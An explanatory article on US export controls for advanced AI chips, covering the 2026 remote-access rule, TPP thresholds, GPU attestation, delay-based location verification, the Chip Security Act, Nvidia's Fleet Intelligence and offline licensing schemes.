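# Trusted Hardware and Governance Controls for Exported AI Systems

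## What is exported and what the rules require

Governments that allow exports of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) technology usually restrict who may have it, where it may be located and what it may be used for. Trusted hardware and governance controls are used to enforce those terms after export. Some controls work inside the chip, which may send a signed report of its identity or stop after a set amount of work until it receives new authorization. Others are procedural or legal, such as audits of the operator, vetting of customers and prosecution in the receiving country. All of them address diversion, the movement of a controlled item to a place, user or use that its export terms do not allow.

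The United States controls most of the supply, so most of the rules are American. Export controls require government permission to send listed goods, software or technology abroad, or to let certain foreigners have them. For goods with both civil and military uses, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations, issues the licences and pursues violations.

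### The forms an exported AI system takes

The most familiar export is hardware. Graphics processing units (GPUs) perform many calculations at once, which makes them suitable for training and running AI models. Exporters ship them as separate chips or installed in servers, and buyers can resell either.

Hardware may also go to a data centre abroad, run by the exporter, a local company or a firm from a third country. The chips stay there while the operator sells their computing power, so a supplier who knows exactly where the chips are may still not know who uses them.

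This sale of computing power is known as remote access. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the term generally means using chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity, without receiving any hardware, software or technology. For example, a company in Shanghai can rent a thousand GPUs in Malaysia.

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, are stored as a file. Anyone with a copy can run the model, and a copy can cross a border without passing through customs.

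AI can also be exported inside a weapon, such as a drone or a missile with automated targeting. The State Department, which maintains the US Munitions List, licenses most weapons exports, and Commerce handles some military items. Items sometimes move from one department's list to the other's. In July 2026, according to BIS's *News and Updates*, the government decided to move certain gun suppressors from the State Department's list to Commerce's. The chip rules described below cover the computing power that AI weapons may depend on, while the weapons themselves fall under these other lists.

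US law also treats it as an export when a company in the United States discloses controlled technology or source code to a foreigner who is not a permanent resident. SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, lists e-mail, phone calls, training sessions and factory tours among the ways this can happen. For years, a conversation in California could therefore be an export, while BIS's published view was that renting a thousand chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company for a year was not.

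### Export, re-export, transfer and the licence

American law distinguishes between exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. An export takes an item out of the United States, a re-export takes it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or use within a single foreign country. A distributor that ships servers from California to Malaysia, then sells some to a firm in Thailand and the rest to a second Malaysian firm, has done all three, and each may need its own permission.

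US export rules still apply to an item after it leaves the country. Under the foreign direct product rule, they also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that such a chip remains under US rules after someone builds it into a foreign-made board or server. Sending an item through a friendly country therefore does not exempt it from those rules. Applied Materials, for example, sent chipmaking machines called ion implanters to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to a blacklisted Chinese company without a licence. In February 2026 it agreed to pay BIS about $252 million, the statutory maximum of twice the value of the shipments.

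A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction, and it specifies the destination, the user and the use. Any one of these can make a licence necessary. Advanced chips need one to go to China because of the destination. They also need one to go to a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Singapore, because of the user; BIS spelled this out in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A shipment to an otherwise acceptable buyer in an acceptable country can still need one because of its intended use, such as weapons development.

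The exporter, or the re-exporter in a third country, applies for a license. BIS reviews the application under a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case by case, and may impose conditions. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed exports to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 case by case. Applicants for these licenses must show that the sale will not reduce chip supply to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product.

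The maximum civil penalty for breaking the terms is about $370,000 per violation or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater, according to an October 2026 legal guide on Mondaq. Most violations require no proof of intent. Criminal penalties reach $1 million and 20 years in prison. Non-US companies are also liable, so a foreign data centre that knowingly buys GPUs exported without the proper licence commits a violation itself.

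### How the rules measure a chip

Regulators need a number that separates a data-centre chip from one in a laptop. The American number is total processing performance (TPP), which Pillsbury, a law firm, traces to a technical note in the control-list entry for advanced chips, 3A090. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

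MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is the basic step in running a neural network. By industry convention it counts as two operations, so the formula multiplies by 2. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Most chips can work at several bit lengths, and the rules use the highest resulting TPP.

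Because of the factor of 2, a chip's TPP equals the trillions of operations per second on the manufacturer's data sheet multiplied by the bit length. The server version of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at about 990 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. It can perform twice as many eight-bit operations a second, which gives the same TPP. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls in the strictest category if its maker designed or marketed it for data centres.

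TPP measures only peak arithmetic performance. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory, which matters a good deal when a model is answering users. The January 2026 policy for China therefore requires both a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, as Pillsbury reports.

### From October 2022 to the AI Diffusion Rule

The present controls began on 7 October 2022, when BIS restricted exports of advanced computing chips, supercomputer components and chipmaking equipment, chiefly to China. In October 2023 it closed some of the gaps. According to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the new package kept the China-wide licence requirement and broadened the controls around it. From 17 November 2023, the licence requirement also covered companies headquartered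 in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever they operated. By the time of the latest rule, shipments to about 40 countries needed a licence regardless of the buyer, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration went much further. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, then relaxed that requirement according to which of three tiers a country was in. Eighteen close allies in the first tier faced few restrictions, and arms-embargoed countries in the third faced severe ones. Most countries were in the second tier, which limited how many chips each could receive and offered special authorisations for approved data centre operators. The rule also introduced the first control on the weights of the most advanced closed models,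 meaning those whose developers do not publish the weights. The licence requirement was worldwide because chips can be resold or rented from anywhere, so controls that cover only a list of dangerous destinations will always leave gaps.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of the agency, told staff not to enforce it in the meantime. *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025) lists the agency's reasons: the burden on industry, friction with countries placed in the second tier, and harm to American innovation. The pre-2025 controls stayed in force. BIS also published guidance that treated supplying advanced chips to cloud providers as a red flag if those providers trained models for companies from arms-embargoed countries, because the models might serve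 weapons programmes or military intelligence (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). A red flag requires a supplier to investigate further before shipping but does not ban the shipment.

For eighteen months the Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced and without a replacement. Renting computing power was the obvious way around the remaining controls. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this to data centres built to sell computing power into China, and probably also to chips smuggled there.

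### The November 2026 rule and its data centre control

BIS issued the replacement, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in mid-November, and it took effect on the 19th. It is an interim final rule, so it is binding while the agency takes comments. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights and the special authorisation for data centres, and adds a licence requirement for chips going to five countries that BIS considers prone to diversion. It refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", the administration's official name for all AI since September 2026.

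Its most original part is an end-use control, a licence requirement that depends on what the chips will be used for. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the site supplies, or will supply, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP (the sum of the individual chips' TPP) to or for companies from restricted countries. The restricted countries are Macau and the 24 countries under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the 24, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as coming from a restricted country if its own headquarters or its ultimate parent's is there, so the rule also covers a Chinese group that rents through a subsidiary in Ireland.

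At 15,800 TPP per H100, the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 760 chips, or about 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a rounder figure of 750, citing the news site TechCrunch. For a newer chip rated at 40,000 TPP, the threshold would be 300 chips. Because TPP is a rate, the calculation depends on how many chips a customer has access to and not on how long the customer keeps them, so 800 H100s for a week would exceed the threshold while 700 for a year would not.

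Splitting capacity among linked data centres does not keep an operator below the threshold, because the rule adds them up. Data centres count as linked if their networks let them share resources and balance work as one pool. It is less clear whether an operator must also add up its customers. BIS's preamble refers in one place to computing power supplied to "an entity" and in another to supply to "companies". Katten advises operators to track the total for each customer group. If three unrelated Chinese customers each rent 300 H100s at one site, the reading determines whether the threshold is crossed, because each customer has under 5 million TPP but together they have more than 14 million.

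An older control also applies. Since 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to ship chips when they are "for an entity" from a restricted country. BIS now interprets that phrase to cover any data centre where such a company bought the chips or has remote use of more than half of the computing power. The two tests catch different arrangements, as some hypothetical cases with H100s show.

| Chips in the data centre | Rented to one Chinese company | TPP supplied | Older control (over half the site) | New control (over 12 million TPP) |
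|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 300 | 4.7 million | Licence needed | No |
| 10,000 | 700 | 11.1 million | No | No |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 15.8 million | No | Licence needed |
| Two linked sites of 5,000 | 400 at each | 12.6 million | No | Licence needed |

The control continues after delivery. If a data centre that bought its chips lawfully later starts supplying restricted companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, and the owner or operator must get a licence even if it had no part in the original sale. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the control also covers indirect customers. If a Japanese start-up rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, or to supply that company with a model, the data centre falls within the rule. The only exemption is for computing used solely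 to recommend products or content, as online shops and social networks do, so a system that also generates text or images does not qualify.

These requirements depend on what the supplier knows, and US export law defines knowledge broadly. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that it includes awareness of a high probability. Under the new rule, the supplier must also obtain information before shipping about the data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone from a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them, and must be able to produce that information. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, and the supplier must resolve the doubt or apply for a licence. Suppliers must also warn buyers who need no licence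 today that a later change of use may require one.

The presumption removes the advantage of not asking. It is less effective against false answers, because the supplier relies on records that the data centre compiled about its own customers. An operator that lies breaks the law itself, but enforcement depends on someone discovering the lie. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing rental contracts may give even honest operators no right to learn who their customers' customers are.

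Lawyers also dispute how much of this BIS has the authority to do. The agency calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", and formally the licence still applies to the movement of hardware. WilmerHale nonetheless reads the rule as an apparent claim to regulate a service, the provision of computing power by foreign companies, under a 2018 statute. BIS itself seemed to think the statute needed amending for this purpose, since it had lobbied for a bill to do so. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) calls the agency's statements about past data centre deals "significant but contestable". That dispute concerns the older control, which BIS says has covered majority rentals since 2023. BIS urges companies that read the control more narrowly to report themselves, though its published advice on cloud computing had suggested the narrower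 reading.

Data centres that were already supplying restricted companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS has not said which factors will count for or against them in a case-by-case review, or what happens to an operator that applies in time but has no answer by the deadline. The comment period closes on 19 January.

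## Checking a chip's identity and location through its hardware

An export licence sets where chips may go, but BIS has no routine way to tell whether they have stayed there. Its officers can ask for papers or visit the building, but there are too few of them to do either often. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024) proposes another method. Each chip would prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it, and the time its reply took to arrive would show how far away it could be.

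### Why advocates want it

Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, describes the usual smuggling route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia buys and imports GPUs legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. The exporter's paperwork can be accurate because the buyer breaks the rules only after the chips arrive.

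Nobody knows how many chips leave this way. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 100,000 controlled GPUs into China in 2024, according to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Its estimates ranged from tens of thousands to a million, depending on the assumptions. That range is too wide for BIS to tell from one year to the next whether its enforcement is working.

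Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to address AI chip smuggling. Days later, eight House members from both parties, led by Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster, introduced a companion bill. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports that the bill would require makers such as Nvidia to build location-verification technology into their chips before exporting them.

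Supporters also present location verification as a way to sell more chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, argues that without location checks BIS must either restrict exports broadly, which sends buyers to Chinese suppliers, or approve them freely and accept large-scale diversion. If officials could see that chips in Malaysia were still there, they could approve more sales to the country. IAPS similarly suggested in 2024 that verification might reduce the need for bans covering whole countries. This argument helps explain why an administration that wanted to expand exports supported the idea. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the government to explore location verification.

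IAPS compares the check to a spam filter, which is worth having even though it misses skilled attackers, and does not claim that it would stop a determined state. A company that fears exposure would probably not try to cheat. An intelligence agency indifferent to exposure could, but it would have to build the deception, keep it running for every cluster and risk an occasional mistake. IAPS sees a larger benefit for investigators at BIS, a small agency that could use a list of chips that have stopped replying, or whose replies fit no plausible location, to decide where to look first.

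### How a chip proves what it is

Attestation is a chip's signed statement of its identity and the software it is running. It relies on public-key cryptography, which uses pairs of keys. The holder of the secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. On a data-centre GPU, attestation has five steps.

1. During manufacture, the maker gives the chip its own secret key and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The chip can sign with the secret key but offers no command for reading it out. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's documents place the key on the chip itself, where it is very small and hard to remove.
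2. When the chip powers up, secure boot begins. A small program that nobody can change after manufacture checks the maker's signature on the firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip, and refuses to load an altered version. Rollback protection stops an owner from reinstalling an old version with a known flaw.
3. The chip computes a short digest of its firmware and settings. Any change to the firmware, however small, produces a different digest. Engineers call these digests measurements.
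4. A server sends the chip a random number. The chip returns the measurements and the number together under its signature. Because the number is new each time, an old reply is useless.
5. A checking service confirms the signature, compares the measurements with the values it expects and returns a pass or a fail.

Nvidia runs the checking service for its own chips. As Nvidia explained when it released its monitoring tool in May 2026, the service compares the chip's evidence with a reference file that the company generates when it builds each version of the firmware. *NVIDIA Attestation*, a summary of the company's documentation, lists another service that reports whether a certificate is still valid, so Nvidia can withdraw trust from a key it knows is compromised.

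Intel runs a similar service for its processors. It calls the machine that produces the evidence the "attester", the service that checks the evidence the "verifier", and whoever acts on the result the "relying party". A bank that rents a server is a relying party, and for an exported chip the relying party would be BIS or the exporter. Even in Intel's design, Nvidia's service checks the GPU, so a government that relied on attestation would also be relying on Nvidia's keys, reference files and servers.

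Passing this check shows that the chip is a genuine Nvidia GPU with a particular identity, running firmware that Nvidia approves. It does not show who owns the chip, where it is or who has rented it.

Nvidia built these features for its cloud customers well before Congress took an interest. Companies that process medical records or unreleased models on rented machines worry that the machine's owner could read them. Confidential computing addresses this worry by running the work in a protected part of the processor. The hardware encrypts data moving between the main processor and the GPU, and it blocks the server's administrator from reading or changing the protected memory. Before sending anything, the customer requests an attestation report to check that the protection is on and the chip is genuine. Speakers at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) traced Nvidia's attestation to this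 use in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. They described extending it to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, in which dozens of GPUs, processors and switches must be verified as a single system.

Export enforcement uses the same report under harder conditions. A cloud customer mainly fears an administrator with a password, but BIS has to consider an owner with months of physical access to the chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that Nvidia did not design confidential computing to withstand advanced physical attacks, and that someone with laboratory equipment might be able to extract the key.

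Tee and Happel propose recognising a chip by its physical quirks. No two GPUs are exactly alike, and small differences in timing show up when many parts of a chip race to update the same counter. Before sale, the maker would run such a race on each chip with many different starting numbers and store the results. After export, a server would send the chip one of those numbers and compare its answer with the stored one. In a test on 24 rented H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. Twenty-four chips is a very small sample for a method meant to distinguish hundreds of thousands, and Tee and Happel have not yet shown that the results stay stable when a chip is moved or heats up.

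### Timing the reply

IAPS explains why satellite receivers are a poor way to locate chips. Satellite signals do not reliably reach equipment inside a data centre, and they are easy to fake. Researchers built a working GPS spoofer for about $200, and others used fake signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong. Locating a chip by nearby wifi networks or its internet address is no more secure, since the owner controls the information the chip receives.

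Delay-based location verification relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place, known as a landmark, sends a random number to the chip and starts a clock. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the server checks the signature and stops the clock. The signal has gone there and back, so

distance ≤ (round-trip time − processing time) × signal speed ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to about 100 kilometres each way.

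Suppose a licence allows a chip to be in Malaysia, and a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives the chip's reply in 5 milliseconds. Even if none of that time went to processing, the chip is within about 500 kilometres. A reply from Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds, so the chip is not there, whatever its owner has done to the network.

The owner can delay a reply by holding it back or sending it by a longer route, but cannot make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), which uses the same formula, therefore calls round-trip time one-sided evidence. A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one doesn't show where the chip is, because the delay could come from distance, a congested line or an owner who is stalling. IAPS deals with this by setting a hard limit. If the reply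 takes longer than a set number of milliseconds, the regulator treats the chip as one that might be in a restricted country, so the burden is on the owner to get a fast reply through.

The figure of 200,000 kilometres a second assumes ordinary fibre. Radio travels through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres a second, so an adversary with a chain of microwave towers or a satellite link could reply faster than fibre allows. A cautious verifier can calculate with the vacuum speed, which nothing can exceed. Each millisecond then allows 150 kilometres, and the Malaysian chip's 5 milliseconds place it within 750 kilometres, which still easily rules out Shenzhen. However, using the vacuum speed makes slower replies less conclusive. A 20-millisecond reply would rule out Shenzhen at fibre speed, which puts the chip within 2,000 kilometres, but not at vacuum speed,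 which raises the limit to 3,000 kilometres.

To rule out the second city, a reply must arrive within the time shown in the table. The times include no allowance for processing. The three shorter distances come from IAPS.

| Landmark | City to rule out | Distance | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | Shenzhen | 2,500 km | 25 ms | 16.7 ms |
| Seoul | Qingdao | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
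| Kuala Lumpur | Singapore | 300 km | 3 ms | 2 ms |
| Gdańsk | Kaliningrad | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |

Real networks make the shorter limits hard to meet because traffic takes detours. IAPS followed a packet from Moscow to New York that covered 11,050 kilometres between cities 7,500 kilometres apart. It also found that an average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, roughly as long as one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times as far. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so at fibre speed a reply slower than 200 milliseconds cannot rule out any location. When IAPS tried the vacuum limit on real measurements, it judged that honest machines might fail more than half the time. The remedy is to put landmarks close to the chips, ideally in the same city. A few per continent would be enough for the Americas, Africa, Australia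 and western Europe, while in East Asia and near Russia each large city might need its own.

Engineers can estimate a chip's location more precisely by measuring the usual delay on each route and correcting for it, but this makes cheating easier. An owner who rents dark fibre, a private optical line with no other traffic, can return replies faster than the corrected estimate assumes, making the chip appear closer than it is. An estimate based only on maximum signal speed places the chip within a larger area, but it is much harder to manipulate this way because it does not assume any congestion.

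Deducting processing time carries a similar risk. If the verifier allows 2 milliseconds for the signature and the owner produces it in half a millisecond, the owner gains 1.5 milliseconds, enough to hide 150 kilometres of distance. The safest approach is to deduct nothing, which loses little precision when the chip signs quickly. Tee and Happel's physical test takes about 2.9 seconds. An owner who sped it up by only 1 per cent would gain 29 milliseconds, more than enough to hide the distance between Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen. Their method identifies chips well at small scale, but it would have to be far quicker, or its duration far more predictable, before it could replace the key in a timing check.

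Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must lie inside every circle. The certificate study placed one GPU within 79 kilometres where landmarks were dense, and another only within 298 kilometres where the nearest landmark was farther away. IAPS cites an algorithm with a median error below 10 kilometres under excellent coverage. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports a more cautious figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to show that a chip is in South-East Asia and not in China, but not to show reliably which side of the Singapore strait it is on or which building it is in.

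The cost of checking chips' locations is modest. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate that the firmware work would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The landmark figure matches an IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. In a 2024 paper, IAPS estimated that the whole system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

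Estimates of the time needed vary more. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of as little as six months, and Avellar and Grunewald say the method could be in place within about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates its feasibility as high but estimates two to four years. The difference depends on whether new firmware on existing chips is good enough. Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, thinks the update would not be much work. But the same 2025 study says the H100's rollback protection is probably too weak and new chips might be necessary, and changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly classes the software method as near-term and says that highly tamper-resistant hardware still needs research.

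This method cannot detect the diversion of chips in transit, as Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge. A chip can reply only once it is installed, powered and connected to a network, and according to Transformer, smugglers typically divert chips before then, while they are in crates or warehouses. The check would still help later if BIS kept a register of exported chips and their destinations. If a server should have come online in Johor in March and has sent no reply by June, that is suspicious even though nobody knows where the server is. Without a register, nobody would notice the missing reply, so the register is about as important to the scheme as the cryptography.

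A chip's location does not identify the customer using it, so a timing check cannot show whether a data centre is complying with BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

As introduced, the US *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require every covered chip to carry mechanisms that "implement location verification" before export. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade body, and TechNet, a technology lobby, asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to have the technology's feasibility reviewed before legislating. In March 2026 the association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

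Nvidia, a member of the association, seems to have been less pessimistic in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes a November 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review in which Foster recalled Nvidia's representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

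The House committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The vote was unanimous partly because the bill's terms had been loosened. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which gives Commerce one year to require that a "chip security mechanism" protect each exported chip. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Commerce can choose software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the text's examples include periodic on-site audits or inventories. The department could therefore comply by sending people to count chips, without requiring any chip to reply to a landmark. Avellar and Grunewald, writing months after the vote, still quote the stricter wording about location verification.

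Within a year, Commerce must also issue a final rule requiring reports to BIS when there is evidence of tampering, or when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. A chip that stops responding, or replies too slowly to rule out China, would therefore have to be reported even without any sign of smuggling. This duty would suit the timing method, if Commerce chose it, because a slow reply does not show where the chip is.

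More ambitious requirements could be four years away, because Commerce has two years to assess "enhanced" mechanisms and up to two more to require them if it chooses. The 2025 version gave one year for the assessment and required the Secretary to act on it. Rehman, who has no legal training and supports the Act, also objects that the register of chip locations and end users is optional and that periodic audits give smugglers time to prepare. The objection about the register is more serious, for the reason given above. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause under which nothing in the bill may be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing.

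The Act is now set to be included in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last consent needed to include it and two other chip bills. Eastland reports this in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing people familiar with the talks, and describes the requirement as a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which fits the looser committee text. Those people expected negotiators to release the final text within days. Both chambers must still pass the bill and the president must sign it. If that happens in December 2026 and the committee's deadlines survive, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the main requirement.

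### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Nvidia announced its own software that would let data-centre operators monitor their GPUs' power use, temperature and errors. It described the service as optional and said that customers would install it themselves. It also said that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors, a reassurance aimed at foreign buyers, some of whom suspected that they did. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia confirmed it was developing location verification that measures communication delays with its own servers and would appear first on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper.

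The tool, called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026 and is free. The operator installs a small program, or agent, on each server. The agent collects GPU readings and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service, which displays them on a dashboard. It can read the machine's state but cannot change it, and Nvidia has published the source code so that customers can see what it collects. The agent also runs the attestation check once a day or on request, and the operator can download a report of the results. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the location check combines server readings with communication delay.

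On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before a Senate committee, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers". Neoclouds are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The tool lets these providers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia will also continue its own checks at customers' sites after delivery.

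The requirement reaches many of the operators the November 2026 rule is aimed at, and it takes effect through a supplier they can hardly do without. It does not cover the smuggling route Grunewald described, in which a distributor or shell company resells the chips without running a cloud. It also leaves out companies that buy GPUs for their own use. The customer gathers the evidence and shows it to auditors, rather than sending BIS a live feed.

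Another gap is attestation for older chips. At its release in May, Fleet Intelligence could monitor Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, but supported attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. An operator of H100s could use it to show an auditor a list of them but not signed proof that each one is genuine. These chips already support attestation for confidential computing, so Nvidia could presumably extend the feature to them.

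Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chip generations it covers or what happens to a provider that refuses. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* also found no published enforcement procedure or penalty. If the Chip Security Act passes in its present form, Commerce will have to decide whether software that the chips' owner installs and runs satisfies the Act.

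## Limits that act inside the chip

A location check leaves enforcement to people. If a GPU licensed for Malaysia responds too slowly, BIS has a reason to investigate, but the GPU keeps working in the meantime. Some researchers want the hardware itself to enforce export terms, so that a diverted chip stops, slows down or can no longer join a large cluster. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed building such limits into every export-controlled data-centre chip.

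Chipmakers already sell something similar. Intel On Demand locks certain features of a processor until the customer buys a licence for them. In October 2023, BIS asked for hardware designs that would limit the training of large models and said it might exempt chips that had them from the controls. An exemption would appeal to exporters because they could sell to buyers whom BIS would otherwise refuse.

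### Offline licensing

Offline licensing lets a chip do a fixed amount of work before it needs a new signed permission. The permission is a small digital file, separate from the export licence that BIS grants to a seller. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives the most detailed design.

1. The regulator writes a file containing the chip's identity number, a serial number for the permission and a number of clock cycles. A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock, which ticks about 2 billion times a second in a data-centre GPU. The regulator signs the file with its secret key.
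2. The owner loads the file onto the server. The chip needs no internet connection, so an isolated data centre can receive its permissions by e-mail.
3. The chip's firmware checks the signature, confirms that the identity number is its own and confirms that the serial number is higher than any it has used before.
4. If the file passes, the chip permanently records the serial number and adds the cycles to its allowance.
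5. The allowance falls as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and looks for another valid file, and without one it does no more computing.

The owner can't copy one permission to thousands of chips because the chip checks the identity number, or load the same permission again every month because it also checks the serial number.

The design relies on permissions that expire because an owner could block a command to stop. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the owner controls all the information that reaches the chip, so a permission that expires is the only reliable remote off-switch.

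Suppose a Malaysian company runs 4,000 H100s at 2 billion cycles a second, and the regulator wants each permission to last thirty days. Thirty days is about 2.59 million seconds, so each permission must cover

2 × 10⁹ cycles per second × 2.59 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 5.2 × 10¹⁵ cycles.

In one scenario, a regulator issues each thirty-day permission a month early, so every chip holds one unused spare. On the tenth day of a permission, a company sells its servers to a smuggler, who switches them off and ships them to China. The regulator finds out and issues no more permissions. In Petrie's design, a chip that loses power also loses the unused part of its current permission, in this case twenty days. The spare survives, so the cluster runs for thirty days in China. If the chips could keep their balance through a power cut, it would run for fifty.

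Time in transit makes no difference, because the counter measures cycles, not dates. A smuggler could leave the servers in a warehouse for a year and still get the thirty days.

In thirty days, 4,000 H100s running at a third of their peak speed perform about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the 10²⁵ training operations above which the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on a model's developer. The table shows how the result changes with the length of the permission and the number of spares, assuming the smuggler switches the chips off for the journey. The 10¹⁵ cycles in the second row come from Petrie's sample permission.

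| Cycles per permission | Lasts | Spares per chip | Running time after diversion | Operations by 4,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 × 10¹⁵ | 30 days | 0 | None | None |
| 10¹⁵ | 5.8 days | 1 | 5.8 days | 0.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 5.2 × 10¹⁵ | 30 days | 1 | 30 days | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 5.2 × 10¹⁵ | 30 days | 3 | 90 days | 10²⁵ |

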